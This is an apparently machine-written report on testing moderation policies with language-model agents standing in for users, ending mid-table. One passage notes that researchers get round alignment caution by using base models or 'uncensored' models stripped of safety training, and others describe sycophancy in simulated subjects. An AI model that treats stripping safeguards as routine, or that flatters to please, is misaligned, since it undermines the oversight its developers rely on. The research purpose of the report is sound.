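# Testing moderation policies on simulated users: when language-model agents can stand in for people

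## What a moderation pilot has to find out, and what ecological validity means

Content moderation is how an online platform decides what its users may post and acts on those decisions. A moderation policy is a rule together with its enforcement, such as a rule against personal insults and the removal of posts that break it. Platforms have mostly learned what a policy does by trying it on some of their users. In the past few years, researchers have also built populations of simulated users, run policies on them and recorded what changed. A simulated user is a language-model agent, a text-generating program that researchers give a profile, a feed, a memory and a set of actions so that it can post and reply in place of a person. A simulated pilot is a trial run of a policy on such agents before it is applied to any real user.

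*From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that experiments on a live platform can harm users and run into ethical, legal and practical limits, whereas a simulation could work quickly through many scenarios, "if validated". Most of the difficulty is in validating the simulation.

### Kinds of policy, and the questions before launch

Moderation can act after a user posts (ex post) or before (ex ante), a distinction that *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) takes from the legal scholar James Grimmelmann. The most familiar ex post measure is removal, but platforms also ban accounts, label doubtful posts, and rank posts lower in other people's feeds. Ex ante measures include showing newcomers the rules and warning a user who is about to break one. Removal takes a post down whatever its author thinks, so the uncertainty lies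 in how people react afterwards. A warning does nothing unless the author heeds it, so a pilot of one depends on human reactions from the first step.

The running example is a warning that Quayside, a fictional platform, plans to show before a user posts an insulting reply. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores each draft reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be an insult. If the score is 0.8 or above, Quayside shows the warning and asks the user to reconsider. The user may post the reply unchanged, edit it or cancel it.

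Katsaros and colleagues report that Twitter ran almost exactly this test on real people for six weeks in early 2021. Quayside would first want to know the size of the effect, which Twitter measured by enrolling 219,052 users and showing the prompt to a random half of them. That half sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other half. Quayside would also want to know which users the policy affects most. Of the enrolled users, 63% wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt, while 8% wrote five or more, so only a small group was interrupted repeatedly.

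A pilot also has to find out how often a policy is enforced wrongly. Before the launch, human annotators judged 1,929 replies that met the criteria for a prompt, and the majority verdict on 5% of them was "not toxic". If that rate held during the experiment, about 10,600 prompts went to people whose replies most readers would not consider toxic. The 5% figure doesn't show which users those were or how many insults the classifier missed.

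Finally, a pilot has to look for side effects, some of which are welcome. The total number of replies did not change significantly, which suggests that the prompt did not silence people. Users revised 22% of the replies that triggered it, but in a sample of 100 revisions, only 37 were less offensive than the draft. Three were more offensive, and 18 only replaced letters of a swear word with asterisks or something similar.

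### The policy effect

All of these questions ask for a difference. The policy effect is the difference in an outcome with the policy and without it, all else equal. Suppose that in one week Quayside's users would write 10,000 replies either way, 500 of them insulting without the warning and 450 with it. Writing Y(0) for the outcome without the policy and Y(1) for the outcome with it, the effect is

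Y(1) − Y(0) = 450 − 500 = −50,

or a fall of 10%. Nobody can observe both numbers, since the same week does not happen twice. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, recall the usual name for this obstacle, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Random assignment is the usual way round it: the group without the warning stands in for what the other group would have done.

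Now suppose that Quayside has two simulators (the figures are again invented).

| | Insulting replies without warning | With warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 500 | 450 | −10% |
| Simulator A | 500 | 350 | −30% |
| Simulator B | 800 | 720 | −10% |

Simulator A has perfect baseline realism, meaning that its agents behave just as real users do within a single condition, but it gets the effect wrong by a factor of three. Simulator B's agents are far ruder than Quayside's users, yet it gets the proportional effect right. Before launch, Quayside can check the 500 against its own records, but not the 450, on which the decision rests. If the true effect is as modest as Twitter's 6.4%, even an error much smaller than Simulator A's would mislead Quayside.

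### Interference

Experiments with random assignment assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own assignment. Social platforms routinely violate this assumption through interference, which means that one user's treatment changes what other users see or do. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that the standard average treatment effect is not well defined without this assumption.

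Suppose the warning directly prevents 30 of Quayside's 500 insults per 10,000 replies, and a further 20 disappear when everyone has it, because people who receive fewer insults retaliate less. The full effect is then a reduction of 50. If Quayside gives the warning to a random half of its users, retaliation falls by about half as much, or 10 insults per 10,000 replies, in both groups. Warned users then post 500 − 30 − 10 = 460 insults per 10,000 replies and unwarned users post 500 − 10 = 490. The experiment yields a difference of 30 and misses two fifths of the full effect. Twitter's data contain slight evidence of such a mechanism. Among replies from people outside the experiment, 2.9% of those to users in the prompted group were offensive, compared with 3.1% of those to users in the other group.

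The distortion can be much larger. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a change meant to increase video sharing in two parallel experiments on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. Sharing rose by 7.8% when they randomised individual users and by 26.6% when they randomised clusters of users who interact with each other. About 90% of the relevant shares stayed within one experimental group under cluster assignment, compared with about half under individual assignment. The true effect on Kuaishou remains unknown, so the case for the larger figure rests partly on artificial networks with a known effect, where cluster assignment removed 87 to 89% of the bias. Quayside should not expect a gap of that size, because sharing leads other users to share, and thinking twice may not spread in the same way.

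Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook message about voting that produced 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of those who saw it. They expect interference to bias most, but not all, estimates towards zero.

Researchers can also design a study to prevent interference, but this limits what they can measure. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of comment sections, users saw only a fixed set of comments, so nobody's new comment could alter what the next person read. This gave a clean estimate for a frozen comment section, but it left out the effect of the discussion that the section would have started, which is usually what matters for a moderation policy.

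A simulated pilot has an advantage here because its operators can run the entire population twice, once with the warning for everyone and once with it for no one, and compare the two totals. The measured effect then includes retaliation, imitation and calming down, although agents may not retaliate or calm down as people do.

### The tests that platforms already have

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the main types of social media experiment. In a survey experiment, respondents see a post or a screenshot and say what they would do. A mock platform is a working imitation of a social media site where participants can click, share and reply. Researchers can therefore record what people do instead of what they say they would do, but participants know they are in a study. In an A/B test, the platform applies a change to a random share of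 its real users, usually without telling them. In a staged rollout, which the paper's comparison does not cover, the platform releases the change to one region or a small percentage of users and then extends it to more. Unless the platform picks the first group at random, it has to compare that group with other regions or earlier weeks, and an event such as an election may account for the whole difference.

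| Test | Cost | Risk to users | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Low to set up; recruitment costs grow with size | Very low, with consent | Low: stated intentions, no social setting |
| Mock platform | Moderate: a site to build, people to recruit | Low, with consent | Limited: real people in an artificial setting |
| A/B test | Low for a platform with the machinery | Real: people meet an untested rule, often unawares | High, but interference distorts the estimate |
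| Staged rollout | Low, but slow | Real, though confined at first | High, with a weaker comparison |
| Simulated pilot | High for a realistic simulator; reruns are easy | None during the test | Low unless checks against people show otherwise |

Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate simulations high on control and scale but low on ecological validity, because synthetic agents lack real behaviour. The ratings are the agreed judgement of five authors on a three-step scale, so they describe tendencies and are not measurements. Still, they reflect the trade-off correctly. A platform that simulates first spares its users an untested rule, but the evidence it gets is not about those users, and they are still at risk if the platform trusts a wrong result.

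### How a simulated user works

In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of language models in social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) find that many different systems share a pattern. Their agents combine a memory with modules for summarising past events, planning and communicating. Designers often build these modules as a chain of prompts, where a prompt is the text that a model receives and continues. One turn for a simulated user on Quayside might run as follows.

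1. The software fetches the agent's profile: Dana, 41, a nurse, interested in local politics, replies often.
2. It fills Dana's feed with a handful of posts, among them a neighbour's remark that Dana's view on parking is idiotic.
3. It searches Dana's memory, a stored log of earlier events, and retrieves two previous quarrels with the same neighbour.
4. It joins profile, feed and memories into one prompt, adds a list of permitted actions (post, reply, like, do nothing) and sends it to the language model.
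5. The model generates an action, here a reply with its wording. The classifier scores the reply at 0.86.
6. In the run without the policy, the software publishes the reply. In the run with it, the model receives a second prompt with the draft, the warning and the choice to post, edit or cancel.
7. The software records the outcome in Dana's memory and, if there is a reply, places it in other agents' feeds.

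The model retains nothing about Dana between turns. Barolo explains that persona, history, surroundings and available actions must all fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Whoever writes the prompt therefore decides what can influence the agent. The warning is also just a few more lines of text. Twitter designed its warning for people in a "hot state", who might calm down if something made them pause. Dana's irritation exists only to the extent that the prompt and the model's training produce text that an irritated person would write, and no time passes in which it could fade.

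### Ecological validity and its neighbours

The usual name for this is ecological validity. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the mid-twentieth century with a narrow meaning, how well a cue indicates a property of the environment. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates this with an observer who cannot perceive a stranger's age directly and guesses it from cues such as grey hair. The correlation between the cue and the true age is the cue's ecological validity. The correlation between the cue and the observer's guess is its utilisation, and the match between guess and truth is the observer's achievement. In this sense, a swear word on Quayside probably has low ecological validity as a sign of hostility among friends who swear at each other for fun. Brunswik's concept describes the environment, not how realistic an experiment is.

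Brunswik had a separate idea for that second problem, representative design. *Keep it real* recounts his objection to a double standard in psychology. Researchers sampled people carefully so that they could generalise to a population, but they picked stimuli and tasks by hand. The rule behind his objection, as Hammond (1998) states it in *Representative Design*, is that results extend only to the circumstances or objects that the researcher has sampled. If a simulated pilot used a thousand carefully balanced profiles and three invented quarrels, its results would not extend beyond those quarrels, however good the profiles were.

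Later psychologists merged the two ideas, and "ecological validity" came to mean that an experiment resembles, and generalises to, the "real world". In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) regard this popular concept as ill-formed, because critics can raise it against almost any experiment without saying which world they mean. They recommend naming the particular context of interest. Following that advice, this report from here on defines ecological validity as the degree to which behaviour in a test setting matches behaviour in the setting the test is about. For the warning, that setting is Quayside during an argument, when the user has already written a reply.

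*Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* defines other, related kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether a measure represents what it is supposed to represent. If Quayside counts insults with the same classifier that triggers the warning, it may count a user who masks a swear word with asterisks as a success, even though the target feels just as insulted. External validity concerns whether an effect holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures. Twitter tested only English replies, and the authors doubt that the result carries over to every culture. *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials* notes that some writers use "ecological validity" for the part of external validity that deals with settings, which is one source of the confusion.

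Internal validity concerns whether the policy caused the observed difference. A simulated pilot can have high internal validity if its two runs differ only in the warning. It may then prove that the warning changed the agents' behaviour, even if the agents obey a notice that most people on Quayside would dismiss without reading.

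## What laboratory and survey research shows about stand-in audiences

Psychologists encountered overly obedient human test subjects long before language models existed. The psychiatrist Martin Orne looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to continue. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes giving a volunteer about 2,000 sheets of numbers to add up, taking away the volunteer's watch and promising to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the volunteer did. When Orne added an instruction to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, people still continued for hours.

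Orne concluded that people who agree to take part in an experiment try to work out its purpose and then try to be useful. Demand characteristics are the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to them. These cues may come from the instructions, the equipment, campus gossip or the procedure itself. Orne (1979) later summarised the point in *This Week's Citation Classic*, writing that the subject is an active participant whose view of the whole situation may change the behaviour under study.

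Suppose Quayside builds a mock platform and recruits people for "a study of online discussion". A participant types an angry reply and the warning appears, which largely reveals what the researchers are interested in. If the participant then cancels the reply, Quayside cannot tell whether the warning calmed them or they were trying to please the researchers. Random assignment does not solve this, because only the group that sees the warning gets the cue, so the measured policy effect includes anything people do to please the researchers.

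Orne suggested checking an experiment by describing its procedure to a comparison group from the same population and asking its members to respond as if they had gone through it. If their answers match the results of the real experiment, the experiment may have measured only people's ideas of how a subject should behave. A language model asked to react to a description of the warning is in much the same position as this comparison group. Its output may well be right, as people's guesses about themselves often are, but a match with the experiment's results would not show that the warning affects people's tempers.

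### Stated and actual behaviour

Mock platforms at least record what people do. DiFranzo, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Upstanding by Design*, used one called Truman, on which scripted accounts play all the other users. Participants spent three days on it and came across several incidents of cyberbullying. They were more likely to step in indirectly, for example by flagging a post, than to confront the bully. Some participants also saw the size of a post's audience and notices that others could see what they had viewed. This made them more likely to flag posts, apparently because they felt watched and therefore accountable.

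After three days of ordinary scrolling, participants were probably less aware of being in a study. But the treatment worked by making people feel observed, and being in a study gave them another reason to feel that way, so the effect could be smaller on a real site. Because the accounts were scripted, participants could also confront a bully without risking a real quarrel.

Surveys are cheaper, and researchers can sometimes compare the answers with actual behavior. In *Self-Reported Willingness to Share Political News Articles in Online Surveys Correlates with Actual Sharing on Twitter*, Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 993 online respondents whether they would share each of 67 pieces of political news, then counted how often Twitter users had shared the same pieces. The correlation was 0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. When the percentage of respondents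 willing to share a piece was 20 points higher, Twitter users shared it about ten times as often. The survey answers therefore help predict which news spreads, but they leave about four fifths of the variation unexplained. Because the respondents and the Twitter users were different people, the study does not show whether individuals share what they say they would.

A much closer match comes from Switzerland, where some towns used to decide on foreigners' citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received a short official description of each applicant. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a survey in which a sample of the same population saw similar descriptions of invented applicants. The study estimated how much each attribute, such as country of origin, counted in the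 survey and in the real votes. In the best survey design, which showed respondents two applicants side by side, the estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the real effects.

That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure effects on a stand-in audience, but the real task was almost a survey already, because voters read a paragraph about a stranger and marked a ballot in private. A Quayside user sees the warning in the middle of a public argument with somebody who has just been rude. Asking people in a survey what they would do in that situation leaves out most of what makes the decision hard.

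### Silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) put survey questions to a language model. They took real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and turned each person's answers on topics such as age, race and party into a short first-person description. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then completed each description with a vote. The model's votes correlated with the real ones at around 0.9 in three presidential elections. The paper called this kind of simulated population a "silicon sample". This was a fairly easy test, because party loyalty alone predicts most American votes and many of the descriptions included it.

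Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*. They gave ChatGPT personas from the same survey and asked it to rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to the human averages, but the simulated answers varied too little, and the relationships between personal traits and answers often differed from those in the human data. The same prompt also gave noticeably different results three months later. In the previous section's terms, baseline realism was good on average, but the patterns a researcher would want to explain were unreliable.

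Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5 but could not analyse six of them because nearly every run gave the same answer. The affected questions included some about political orientation and moral philosophy, on which people routinely disagree.

These models are old, but newer ones have the same fault. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report from September, finds that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Pew Research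 Center also notes studies finding that AI estimates understate disagreement in public opinion. These faults are compatible because the synthetic respondents vary too little within each group and too much between groups. In a simulated pilot, Dana the nurse would then react as 41-year-old nurses supposedly react, and Quayside might see a large difference between nurses and students that its real users don't show.

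### Digital twins

An obvious remedy is to give the model more information than a few demographic facts. A digital twin is a simulated user built from one real person's answers and compared with that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of the idea. Each twin received its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The humans and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 pre-registered studies, whose plans the researchers had fixed in advance. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

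Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between human and twin answers across people, which is high if the twins of people who score high also score high.

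| What the simulated respondent rests on | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but random answers already reach 63%. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the 14 demographic facts improved accuracy almost not at all, though it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how one measure can improve without the other. Suppose that two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins that also have the personal answers might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point per person, but the second pair ranks the two people correctly. Even so,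 the average correlation was about 0.2, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

The paper describes five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answers were closer to those of the model without any personal information than to those of the person it represented. The second is stereotyping, since the full twins' answers were closest to those of the versions that had only demographic facts. The third is representation bias, since twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

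The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers expressed more trust in people than their human counterparts' answers did, and more comfort with hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. The fifth is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly whether or not their human counterparts did, and they failed to reproduce some familiar irrational patterns in human choice, such as the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when it is in the middle of the range.

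Several of these faults affect how well simulated users can test the warning. In the Twitter experiment, a small group of users wrote many of the offensive replies, and there is no reason to expect them to be moderate or typical. Twins also did worse where social desirability was at stake and seemed inclined to give the respectable answer. When a polite message asks someone to reconsider an insult, the respectable choice is to back down, so Quayside should expect its simulated users to do so more readily than real users would.

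In the twins' favour, individual behaviour is hard to predict by any method. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal information plus up to 650 people's answers to the question being predicted, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to that question, did as well as the conventional model did with about 180 people's answers. A platform also needs only the total over all users, not what Dana's real counterpart would do, and errors about individuals can cancel in that total.

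In this study, the twins' errors did not cancel out well enough. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. On 105 of the 164 outcomes, the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Better models did not fix this. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the best correlation they reached with any set-up was 0.232, with the older GPT-4.1.

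Specialised models have not improved on these results so far. The makers of Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, wrote that it could "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that the claim soon drew methodological criticism. In Peng and colleagues' test, twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT.

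### Predicting the results of experiments

These findings concern answers within a single condition. A simulation can get those wrong and still get the effect right, as Simulator B did in the earlier example. The evidence on effects is better. For a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects. They used GPT-4 to simulate people's answers in each condition, then subtracted one condition from the other, as a simulated pilot would. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

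The work has since appeared in *Nature* in a revised form, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) confirms the strong correlation but reports that the predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects. Both findings can hold because correlation does not depend on scale. Suppose Quayside is considering three wordings of its warning that would really reduce insults by 2, 6 and 10%, and a simulation predicts 6, 18 and 30%. The correlation is 1, but every prediction is three times too large. Quayside could use this simulation to pick the best wording, but not to decide whether even that wording would reduce insults enough to justify interrupting users.

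Picking the best wording may also be harder than the headline correlation suggests. Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a further test on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Matching experts is not a demanding standard if they also find such comparisons difficult.

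Quayside also wants to know whom the warning affects. In statistics, a main effect is the overall difference a treatment makes, and an interaction is a difference that depends on something else, as when a warning works on newcomers but not on regulars. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. This agrees with the twins' results on individuation. A model whose simulated people are too much alike, or differ mainly by stereotype, is poorly suited to predicting which people a policy will affect.

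Some researchers ask the model to predict a study's result directly instead of simulating people. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had GPT-4 forecast the findings of one large study of emotions, gender and social perception. Its forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.07.

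Both the survey archive and this study rest largely on people's answers to questions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used field experiments, which are randomised trials on people in their ordinary setting and are closer to what a platform does. They extracted 1,261 conclusions from 276 experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, the model read a description of the experiment and chose among three statements: the true conclusion, its reverse, and a claim of no relationship. In a typical set, the statements were that housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it or are unrelated to it. GPT-4o, prompted to think about the decisive factors first, chose correctly 78% of the time.

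Random choice would score 33% on this task, but a guesser who never picked "no relationship" would probably get nearer to half, because published papers mostly report that something had an effect. The task also tests only the direction of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed any effect sizes from the conclusions because they considered magnitudes still difficult to predict. Quayside would have learned little beyond what it already suspected from a correct prediction that "the warning reduces insults".

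The model also repeated its errors. Chen and colleagues asked it each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A platform that reran its simulation and always got the same answer would therefore learn very little about whether the answer was correct.

Chen and colleagues name ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas as the topics on which prediction suffers, and a rule against insults falls under social norms. Their statistics support this list only weakly. No topic by itself had a significant effect on accuracy. In some set-ups, accuracy depended on the combination of a topic with the positive or negative tone of the conclusion, but in the set-up that scored 78%, none of these combinations was significant at the 5% level. The list is a reason to check predictions on the weak topics, but not a reason to trust predictions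 on the others.

Training on past experiments seems to help models predict human answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) an existing model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before fine-tuning and 13% better than GPT-4o's. This measure compares answers within each condition, so it does not show how much estimates of the experiments' effects improve.

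### Results in the training data

A language model that correctly predicts the result of a published experiment may have already processed that result in training, because its training data include journal articles, press reports and textbooks. This is usually called contamination, or leakage. In *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) said that for a simulation to be fair, the training data must not contain results of the experiment, since the model might otherwise just repeat them. They conceded that this is difficult to enforce when somebody else has trained the model.

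Peng and colleagues found what looks like leakage when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option someone has preselected for them. A famous study showed this effect for organ donation. The digital twins displayed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a newly designed version. The researchers would have concluded that the twins share this human tendency if they had tested only the classic version.

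One way to guard against leakage is to test models on experiments that came out after their training data end. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, was more accurate on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. This is only partly reassuring, because economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it. In a stricter and more convincing test, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that their correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or publicly posted before the cutoff. So leakage cannot explain all of the models' success at predicting survey experiments.

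Opinion polling offers a similar comparison between well-covered and new questions. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a synthetic poll came within 2.1 points of a real one on approval of President Trump, on which pollsters constantly publish new figures, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Elections are an even cleaner test because no result exists beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races and puts the typical error of synthetic data at 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight published both reports and has an interest in the outcome because it sells surveys of human respondents, although Pew's findings point the same way.

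### What a stand-in audience has to share with the real one

Researchers who generalise from volunteers to the public assume, usually without needing to say so, that the volunteers have the same kind of mind as everyone else, respond to similar incentives, answer independently of one another, and do not know the result in advance. Orne's work shows that human volunteers do not meet all of these assumptions perfectly, and researchers who use language models need to justify each one separately.

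A psychologist can test an idea on 200 students and expect it to hold, with luck, for other people because they have the same kind of mind. A laboratory distorts the students' behaviour, but they still have ordinary human memory, temper and limited attention. A language model has learned to produce text like that of people, but the resemblance can weaken after changes that people would barely notice. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios on which earlier work had found close agreement between models and people. The agreement fell significantly, by an amount that depended on the model. Success on one set of scenarios is therefore weak evidence about the next, and Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to check the match for their own experiment. Bickley, an economist who commented on the *Nature*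 paper, makes a related distinction between predicting human responses and understanding them.

A survey respondent has little at stake but brings habits formed in situations where something was at stake. Real Quayside users want to win the argument, keep their friends and get to bed. A simulated user has none of these motives, and the prompt can only describe them. But during the model's training, people rewarded answers they liked. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, among the faults of simulated subjects. This is close to the behavior of Orne's helpful volunteer, and the cue is, if anything, stronger, because the warning makes up a good part of the text the model has to continue. Mentioning the warning may also change how the model fills in other details, for instance by suggesting that Quayside is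 a strict site or that Dana is a habitual offender, in which case the two runs differ in more than the policy.

The assumption of independence is what makes large samples worth having. If each person errs in his or her own way, the errors average out, and the expected squared error of a mean from n people is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. Agents that run on one model share its errors. If b is the shared error and s the spread of the agents' answers around it, the expected squared error is

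b² + s²/n,

and only the last term shrinks as the population grows. Peng and colleagues' twins missed the human average by 0.352σ, which gives b² ≈ 0.12σ². A random sample of about eight people would do as well, and the paper itself puts the figure at about ten. Morris and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when they went from 500 agents to 5,000 and the error barely moved.

Simulation errors can do less damage to an estimate of a policy's effect. An error that is the same with and without the warning cancels out when Quayside subtracts one run from the other, which may partly explain why models predict effects better than they reproduce individuals. If the agents share an error in how they react to the warning, that error remains, and adding more agents will not reveal it. Human data can, which is why *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* mainly studies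 ways to combine model predictions with human subjects instead of replacing them.

The last assumption, no prior knowledge of the result, is the only one of the four that a language model can fully meet. It does so when the experiment is new and nobody has reported anything like it. Quayside's warning falls well short of this, because Twitter's researchers published the results of an almost identical prompt in 2021, and any recent model has probably processed them. If Quayside's simulated users sent 6% fewer insults, the figure might reflect how people behave, or it might just repeat the published result. A policy with no published precedent, or an experiment that Quayside ran itself and never made public, would give a fairer test.

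## Building the simulated users

### Whom to represent

Before writing Dana's profile, Quayside has to decide which people its simulated users should represent. A random sample of registered accounts would include many people who rarely post, but the warning concerns people who write or receive replies.

How active the offenders are also matters, and this differs between platforms. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, analysed nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia. On Reddit the most active users were the most toxic as a group, while on Wikipedia the least active were. "Toxic" in this literature usually means rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion, as scored by a classifier such as Google's Perspective. A population modelled on Quayside's busiest accounts would include the main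 offenders if Quayside resembles Reddit, but miss many of them if it resembles Wikipedia.

Researchers often pick the busiest accounts anyway, because only those have written enough to imitate. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, chose people who often reply to politicians on X, and they acknowledge that their results describe the most engaged part of the political debate. Unlike outside researchers, Quayside has logs of who writes replies and how often, so it can draw its sample from them.

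### Where the profiles come from

A census is the cheapest source of profiles for simulated users. It gives the true proportions of ages, occupations and regions, and profiles drawn from it don't reveal anyone's private life. But a platform's users don't mirror a country's population, and censuses don't record how people behave in an argument. Surveys add opinions and habits, with the respondents' consent, but they may not add much accuracy. In the digital twin study, using hundreds of personal answers was barely more accurate than using 14 demographic facts.

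There is a strong case for using real accounts to test a rule against insults, because they show what people actually did, including whom they answered and which swear words they used. The main argument against using them is privacy. Münker and colleagues point out that the people whose posts they used never agreed to have a model copy their style, and that such a model could attribute invented statements to a real person. They see no complete solution, because invented personas would protect privacy but only data from real individuals can show that a simulation is realistic. They chose not to publish their data or their fitted models.

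A sample of an account's posts can also be too small to show the behavior a moderation test needs to capture. Suppose one in 200 of Dana's real replies is an insult. The probability that a sample of 20 replies contains no insults is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, and a profile based on such a sample would describe Dana as civil. Quayside should at least count the insults in each account's full history instead of relying on a few recent posts.

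### Choosing a model

Developers first train a chatbot's base model to continue text from the web, which includes a great deal of social media. They then align the model by training it to follow instructions and avoid offensive or dangerous output. Barolo notes that alignment makes models overly cautious for simulating social media, and that researchers can get round this by fine-tuning a base model. Researchers can also use an uncensored model, whose safety training has been removed, as in the COSMOS simulator of *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025).

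*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that alignment makes a difference. The researchers had nine freely downloadable models write one-sentence replies in place of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. If the imitation were perfect, the classifier would be right 50% of the time. With a description of the user in the prompt, which is the usual method, it was right at least 85% of the time for every model. After the researchers tried a range of improvements, it was still right 70 to 80% of the time.

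Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect, and instruction-tuned versions were easier. Greater size did not help, as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was no harder to detect than the version with 8 billion. That is convenient for Quayside, since Barolo warns that the cost of large models rises sharply when they have to simulate a whole population. The tested models date from 2023 to 2025 and most are small, so newer ones may well be harder to detect.

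It is not always a problem for a simulated pilot if its users can be told apart from real people. After the researchers improved the prompts, the strongest clue was average word length, which has no obvious bearing on whether someone heeds a warning. But toxicity, which moderation is meant to address, was among the hardest traits for the models to copy. The toxicity of the replies was one of the strongest clues for nearly all models, and on X and Reddit it became more important as the other differences shrank.

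### Prompting or fine-tuning

Prompting doesn't change the model, so Quayside could rewrite every profile in an afternoon. Fine-tuning on posts from the platform requires data and computing power, and the builder may have to repeat it when the platform changes.

Pagan and colleagues added one technique at a time and measured how the classifier's accuracy changed:

| Added to the prompt or model | Effect on detection |
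|---|---|
| Description of the user | None, or slightly easier to detect |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | 2 to 6% harder to detect |
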